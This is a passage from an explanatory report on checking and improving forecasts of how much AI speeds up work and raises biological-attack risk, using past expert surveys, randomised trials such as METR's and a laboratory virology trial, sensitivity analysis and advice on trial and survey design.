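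The experts' forecasts were reasonable given the evidence available at the time. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with set coding tasks, which found time savings of 21% and 56%. The experts' forecasts of 38–39% are about halfway between the two. But neither experiment tested experienced developers on large projects they knew well.

The two trials don't show whose forecasts to trust. In the software trial, the people closest to the work made the smallest forecasting error, but in the biology trial, the virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates.

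### Headcount

Nobody has yet compared a forecast of the number of AI-assisted attackers with the actual number. The main danger is counting everyone who could attack as someone who would. In Righetti's model, about 220 million people have enough money to attempt an attack, but his rates of radicalisation imply only 2.6 serious attempts a year without AI, or one for every 83 million people. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the rate of attempts.

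A headcount can also be too high because it includes people who would not use AI. SaferAI's cyberattack model assumes every attacker uses AI, and Anthropic's first growth estimate assumes that within ten years everyone will use it for the tasks it covers. In mid-2026, about 39% of American workers used generative AI for work in a given week. At that rate, multiplying today's whole workforce by a gain measured among users would make the headcount about 2.6 times too high. Adoption is still rising, so the ten-year assumption could still hold.

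### Baseline rate

For rare events, the longest record comes from a survey by the American senator Richard Lugar. As Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, explains, 85 of the 132 security experts he approached replied. They estimated the chance of four kinds of attack somewhere in the world within ten years:

| Attack | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% |
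| Biological, with numerous deaths | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical, with numerous deaths | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb"), affecting much of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

No nuclear, biological or radiological attack of this kind happened in those ten years. The chemical question is harder to score, because insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to bombs in 2006 and 2007 but the explosions caused most of the deaths.

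The evidence that the experts were far too pessimistic is weak. If their three medians were right and the risks were independent, the chance of ten years without any of the three attacks was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 38%. Ten years without an attack therefore favour a near-zero forecast over the experts' forecast by only 2.6 to 1. If the same risks had continued for a second decade, the chance of no such attack in twenty years would have been 15%, so twenty years without one would be stronger evidence but still not conclusive.

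The Lugar survey put the combined five-year risk of any of the attacks it covered at up to 50%, so five years without one would have been at least as likely as not. Arms Control Wonk (2009), an arms control blog, nevertheless remarked after four years without an attack that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid.

Another of Lugar's questions is a better test because its answer is a number. He asked how many more countries would have nuclear weapons within ten years. The median answer was four, and 69 of the 77 people who replied expected at least two. Only North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006, could count as a new nuclear state, so the median was at least four times the actual number. The 77 answers amount to only one case, though, because they all concern the same decade and the experts shared much of the same information.

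A later warning adds little. Kellerhals (2008), in *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*, quotes a commission set up by the US Congress, which thought it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013 "unless the world community acts decisively". If no such attack happened, the commission's supporters could credit decisive action. Its forecast also covers some of the same years as Lugar's.

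In a newspaper article responding to Lugar's survey, Carl Bialik argued that arms experts naturally tend to overstate risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable (cited in Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024, *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*). This is plausible, but Lugar's survey can't separate self-interest from honest error.

News coverage of the survey also made the risk look higher. Most of the 2005 news reports on the nuclear risk that Baxter and colleagues quote give the average estimate of 29%, although half of the experts had said 20% or less. A few very high answers raised the average, including those of four experts who thought a nuclear attack within ten years was certain. Anyone who took a baseline from the news would have started from the higher number without knowing it.

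Recent baselines are much lower than the one in Lugar's survey. Its 20% chance of a biological attack over ten years is about 2.2% a year, compared with 0.15% in Righetti's model and 0.3% in the survey of biology and biosecurity experts by Williams and colleagues. The newer figures are for deadlier, and therefore rarer, events, so Lugar's survey does not show that they are too high.

### Uplift factor

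Both trials with advance forecasts tested AI on long, difficult work. People who expected large gains may have based their forecasts on tests of what the AI knew. According to a post for METR, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Novices in the laboratory trial could use that model, but it did not help them nearly as much with bench work as its score would suggest.

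In software, people have often measured uplift by self-reports or the amount of code written rather than by finished work. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of software teams, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. In May 2026, individual developers were still seeing gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. An uplift factor based only on each developer's output would leave out the added review time, bugs and incidents.

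People sometimes underestimate the uplift factor. The programmers in the 2022 experiment by Peng and colleagues did so after one short task that suited AI unusually well. Overestimates may therefore be more likely for long projects than for small, self-contained tasks, though three trials are too few to establish this.

### Share of work affected

Economists often start from exposure, the share of work that AI could speed up. Estimates range from about 20% of GDP in Acemoglu's growth forecast to 60% in Aghion and Bunel's. In mid-2026, American workers used generative AI during 6.3% of their hours. Treating exposure as current use would therefore make this factor roughly three to ten times too high.

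Acemoglu avoided this mistake by counting only the exposed tasks for which AI would be profitable within ten years, which make up 4.6% of the economy. He put the labour saving on those tasks at 27%, so AI would save about 1.2% of all labour by the mid-2030s. Two years after his first draft, workers already reported using AI for 6.3% of their hours and saving 2.2%.

The two sets of numbers are not fully comparable, because one measures a share of GDP and the other a share of hours, and the workers estimated their own savings. They would have to overestimate by a factor of 1.8 for the true saving to be as low as Acemoglu's ten-year figure. Even a real time saving may not raise output by as much. Still, his estimate of the share of work affected now looks too low.

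### Why an estimate can be too low

AI can improve faster than forecasters expect. In the survey behind *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, most experts expected that between 2030 and 2040 AI would gain several abilities that could increase the risk of an epidemic, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. By April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 had already reached one of them by matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

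Biosecurity experts and superforecasters thus expected AI to reach a test score later than it did, while similar groups expected too much from AI in the laboratory. Someone who learns from only one of these mistakes will adjust every forecast in the same direction, upward for the first or downward for the second.

A trial's result also goes out of date quickly. Four new frontier models were released while the laboratory trial was running. Its participants had GPT-5 for only about the last 12 of 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. In April 2026, a coding agent solved cybersecurity challenges that nearly all participants in a trial had failed to complete a few months earlier.

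Trials can also lose the people who gain most, as METR's second trial did. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy users may have been less willing to join the first trial too, but they could not tell whether this affected the result. Secret AI use in the control group can also lower an estimate, but it did not matter much in the laboratory trial, where only four of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI to study and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

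Novices may also get less help from a model than it could provide. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the novices who used them. Righetti adds in a post for METR that other companies may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A trial that starts soon after a model's release would miss the effect of these tools.

Finally, a forecast may leave out whole groups of people or kinds of work. Righetti covers only individuals and very small groups who make known viruses, and says his result may be better read as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. When he adds a scenario, which no trial has measured, in which AI helps people find new dangerous viruses, his estimate rises from 14,000 deaths a year to 50,000 (range 3,000 to 984,000). That addition multiplies the result by 3.6, more than the 2.8-fold error in the uplift factor for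 the laboratory trial.

The laboratory result may even have led forecasters to overcorrect. After learning it, their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% would in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues later reported that models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes that had misled participants.

### How many cases support each verdict

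The table counts only predictions that can be compared with a later result or measurement:

| Factor | Direction of error | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift factor of existing AI | Usually too high | Two advance forecasts too high, one later guess too low |
| Baseline rate | Too high | Two (novices without AI, new nuclear states) |
| Headcount | Unknown | None |
| Share of work affected | Too low | One (Acemoglu) |
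| Date at which AI reaches an ability | Mixed | One too late (virology test), one too early (AI 2027) |

The laboratory trial counts towards both of the first two rows, so those rows are not independent. AI 2027 counts as too early because the quantities that could be measured had moved more slowly than it predicted.

The table can suggest where to look for errors, but it has too few cases to show how large a correction to make. The advance forecasts that were too high all concerned AI that people could already use. A forecast of what today's AI will do this year is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. In a forecast several years ahead, faster progress or new kinds of users could outweigh that error.

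## How can an estimate be checked and improved?

There is no standard correction, so forecasters have to test each estimate against the evidence for its factors. Righetti's figure for laboratory success is a good example because a trial has since measured something close to it.

### One revision from start to finish

In Righetti's scenario, AI raises science graduates' laboratory success by 10 percentage points, from 1% to 11%. In the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it completed the core tasks:

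difference = 4 ÷ 77 − 5 ÷ 76 = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 points

The simple formula for the standard error of a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂) = 3.8 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −8.8 to +6.1 points. This formula is unreliable with so few successes, but the range given earlier, about −10 to +7, is similar. Both ranges exclude the 10 points in the scenario.

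The next step is to convert the result into a success rate for science graduates. Subtracting 1.4 points from a baseline of 1% would give a negative rate, so the central value has to come from a ratio. Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives 1.32 for the core tasks (0.69 to 2.35), which turns 1% into 1.3%. For a cautious upper limit, a forecaster can add the 6.1 points to the baseline. The table keeps all of Righetti's other inputs at their values without AI:

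| Basis for the graduates' laboratory success | Success rate | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 0.17% |
| Trial, central ratio | 1.3% | 0.19% |
| Trial, highest ratio | 2.4% | 0.23% |
| Trial, highest percentage-point gain | 7.1% | 0.42% |
| Righetti's scenario | 11% | 0.57% |

For mid-2025 models, the laboratory factor therefore barely changes the forecast. The result also weakens the case for doubling radicalisation, which Righetti justified by arguing that people would know AI had greatly improved their chances. But the trial did not test people with doctorates. If AI still doubled their success, the risk would be 0.31%, and most of the increase would come from an unmeasured assumption.

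### How far the trial matches the scenario

Righetti describes in an appendix the trial that his scenario assumes. It differs from the real one in several ways:

| | Trial in the scenario | Trial of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 science graduates | 153 people, 81% of them undergraduates |
| Time | Three months | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Supplies | Participants buy their own, with a budget of $100,000 | Provided in a fully equipped laboratory |
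| Work | One complete project | Separate tasks, some of them simplified |
| Control group | Internet and AI models of 2023 | Internet without AI |

The supplies and the separate tasks made success easier in the real trial, which may be why its control group did better than Righetti's 1%. The shorter time and the participants' lack of a degree made it harder. Because the control groups also differed, the same new model would show a smaller gain in Righetti's trial than in the real one if the AI models of 2023 help at all.

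Nobody has measured these effects, so the 1.3% is only a starting point. But most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed thought that success in the trial's tasks would correlate closely with success in a complete project.

The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, since newer models avoid several of the mistakes that misled its participants. A forecaster can still use its baseline, because what novices achieve without AI changes slowly, but should not reuse its uplift factor. Until someone repeats the trial, 1% to 11% seems a reasonable range for the graduates' success rate, though this is a judgement. If nothing else changes, that range gives a yearly risk of 0.17% to 0.57%.

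Newer studies are also larger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with 527 teams of non-experts. It compared access to a then-unreleased model with ordinary internet access, and the researchers tried to balance the groups by participants' experience with AI.

### Varying one factor at a time

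A sensitivity analysis shows which factors deserve better evidence. The forecaster moves one factor from the bottom of its range to the top, keeps the others at their central values and records how far the result moves. This is the outcome for four factors in Righetti's model without AI:

| Factor | 90% interval | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per million people with doctorates | 0.03 to 3 | 0.06% to 1.3% |
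| Attempts per million science graduates | 0.003 to 0.3 | 0.14% to 0.53% |
| Chance of escalation | 10% to 40% | 0.09% to 0.35% |
| Number of science graduates | 10 to 40 million | 0.15% to 0.21% |

The rate of attempts among people with doctorates affects the risk most. The ranking of inputs can change if a decision depends on the uplift factor instead of the risk. The chance of escalation then has no effect, because it is the same with and without AI. The rate of attempts among people with doctorates still matters, because the uplift factor falls from 18 to 3 as that rate goes from the bottom of its range to the top.

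Varying one factor at a time misses the effect of combinations. Righetti found that estimated yearly deaths stayed below 10,000 after raising the graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 after raising their attempts to one per million. Raising both led to more than 100,000. Forecasters should therefore also vary factors together when AI could plausibly change them at the same time.

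### Measuring the end result

A forecaster can replace several factors with one measurement of the end result. For example, 6.6% of the control group in the 2025 trial succeeded at all three core tasks. Using that figure avoids having to estimate how success in one task depends on success in another. Similarly, counting software releases instead of lines of code accounts for any delays in review.

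Measuring the end result directly catches bottlenecks, double counting and links between steps. But the result comes from one group of people using one set of tools, and it doesn't show which step caused a disappointing result. Nobody can measure the end result of a biological attack, so in that forecast a measurement can replace only part of the chain.

### Asking for the total directly

A direct forecast of the total can reveal something the formula leaves out, such as another route to the same outcome. Righetti asked his reviewers for a ten-minute estimate of the risk before they worked through the factors, and several later gave final answers that differed from what their own factors implied. A large gap between the direct forecast and the formula's result is a reason to look for a missing factor or an implausible input.

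Direct forecasts can also test how strongly a model responds to a change. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues raised their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7% when they imagined novices succeeding five times as often, and to 1.3% when they imagined ten times. Multiplying laboratory success by the same amounts for everyone except people with doctorates in Righetti's model gives similar increases:

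| Novices' success rises | Risk rises, direct forecast | Risk rises, Righetti's model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.7 times |

The match supports the share of risk that the model assigns to novices. It doesn't confirm the level of risk, and the forecasters were also considering accidents.

Forecasters who have seen the same evidence can make the same error. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, estimates moved much closer together after participants had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the participants had never compared answers.

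### Comparing with totals already observed

A forecaster can apply the formula to a past period and compare the result with what happened. METR reported in early 2026 that Claude Code authored about 4% of commits on GitHub. Even if nobody would have made those commits otherwise, they raised the total by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.96 = 1.04. A forecast that Claude Code had already doubled GitHub's commits would therefore need another explanation, such as developers submitting the tool's code under their own names.

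Productivity statistics can reveal only large errors in an estimate, because many other things affect productivity. If someone estimated that AI accounted for 1.8 points of the 2.5% growth in American labour productivity in the year to early 2026, that would imply everything else added only 0.7 points, which would be surprising but not impossible.

When attacks are rare, it helps to check an earlier step in the chain, such as the number of attempts. Righetti's rates imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year without AI, far more than the number of epidemics. If one attempt in ten became known, a decade should produce about 2.6 known cases, with a 7% chance of none. A decade without a known case would be evidence that the rates were too high. But if AI doubled the number of attempts, the expected number of known cases per decade would be 5.2, which is hard to distinguish from 2.6 by counting.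 The test also depends on the share of attempts that become known, which is a guess.

### Better trials

Trials are becoming harder to run because many people refuse to work without AI, so METR has proposed several other designs.

Shorter trials with higher pay could persuade more people to agree to work without AI. If tasks take two hours on average, paying for 800 of them costs $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. The cost will grow as work without AI takes longer relative to work with it. A short trial also gives people little time to learn new tools and leaves out projects that last for weeks.

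Researchers can also set the tasks themselves, so that participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, randomised whether people had an AI agent's help in reproducing the results of 20 scientific papers. Having that help more than halved the time people took. The true gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit before the work was finished.

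A time limit on tasks can lower the measured speed-up. Suppose eight of ten people need two hours without AI and the other two need six. Under a three-hour limit, those two are recorded as taking three hours, so the average falls from 2.8 hours to 2.2. If everyone needs one hour with AI, the measured speed-up is 2.2 times instead of 2.8. The main weakness of tasks chosen by researchers is that they may not resemble people's real work.

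If a trial randomises by person, each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI are even more likely to refuse to take part. The trial also becomes less precise. With 57 developers, a few unusually fast people in one group could make AI appear to have an effect, however many tasks each developer completes.

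Another option is to give the control group older AI, as in the trial that Righetti describes. People may accept this more readily, but the trial then measures only the gain over the older AI. To get the total gain, that result must be multiplied by an earlier estimate of the older AI's uplift, which brings in that estimate's errors.

Researchers also have to decide whether to measure what AI does in typical use or the most it can do. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, participants often use AI less than researchers expect, and some don't know that they can upload pictures of their experiments. Training participants helps to show what skilled users could do with a model, but the results may overstate what untrained people would achieve.

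When successes are rare, a trial needs large groups to detect an increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 16.6%, a repeat of the laboratory trial would need about 160 people in each group, twice as many as in 2025. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level for new causal claims (0.005 instead of the usual 0.05), which would raise the number to about 270 per group. Waiting for that much certainty about a dangerous ability could be a mistake, so researchers should report the confidence interval even when a result misses the threshold.

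The guidelines also call for using the same model version throughout a trial. This makes the result easier to interpret, but it may describe an outdated model. In a post for METR, Righetti suggests running in-depth trials about every six months and using cheaper tests for individual models in between. He thinks finding skilled staff is a greater obstacle than money, and notes that the plan works only if a company can still tighten safeguards after releasing a model.

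### Better questions, and taking AI away

Surveys are much cheaper. METR paid about 70% of its 349 respondents an average of $200 each, or roughly $49,000. It recommends asking about the value of work instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers themselves. Managers see what a team delivers and may have less reason to give credit for speed alone. But nobody has shown that their answers are more accurate, and a manager who chose to buy AI tools may want to believe that they help.

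METR also asked people how much of their salary they would give up to keep AI for one month. The median answer was 29%. If pay equaled the value of a person's work, losing AI would reduce that value by 29%, which implies an uplift factor of 1 ÷ 0.71 = 1.4. This matches the lowest of METR's median answers about value, but it is weak support because employers receive much of the gain and some respondents named more than their entire estimated wage.

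METR therefore suggests removing some respondents' AI access for a month, so that their answers have consequences, and asking employers the same question. If researchers chose these respondents at random, they could also compare their work with that of respondents who kept access. The employer would lose output during that month. The result might also be too high, because someone who has organised their work around AI may do worse without it than someone who never had it.

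### What an estimate should state

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to state the people, tasks, setting and AI system to which a result applies. A multiplicative estimate combines several results, so it needs a fuller description. Readers should expect to find:

- **Population:** whom the headcount covers, and whom researchers studied to get the uplift factor. The revision above applies a result from mostly undergraduates in the Boston area to science graduates worldwide.
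- **Outcome:** what counts as success, how long people have to achieve it, and whether the factor measures speed, success or value.
- **Model and date:** which AI people used, when, with which safeguards, and what the comparison group had instead.
- **Source of each factor:** whether someone measured it, borrowed it from another group or judged it. In the revision, the ratio of 1.32 comes from a trial but the baseline of 1% is a judgement.
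- **Range:** the interval for every factor and for the result, the probability it is meant to cover, and whether the central figure is a mean or a median.
- **Dependence between factors:** which errors could move together, and which factors AI could change at the same time.
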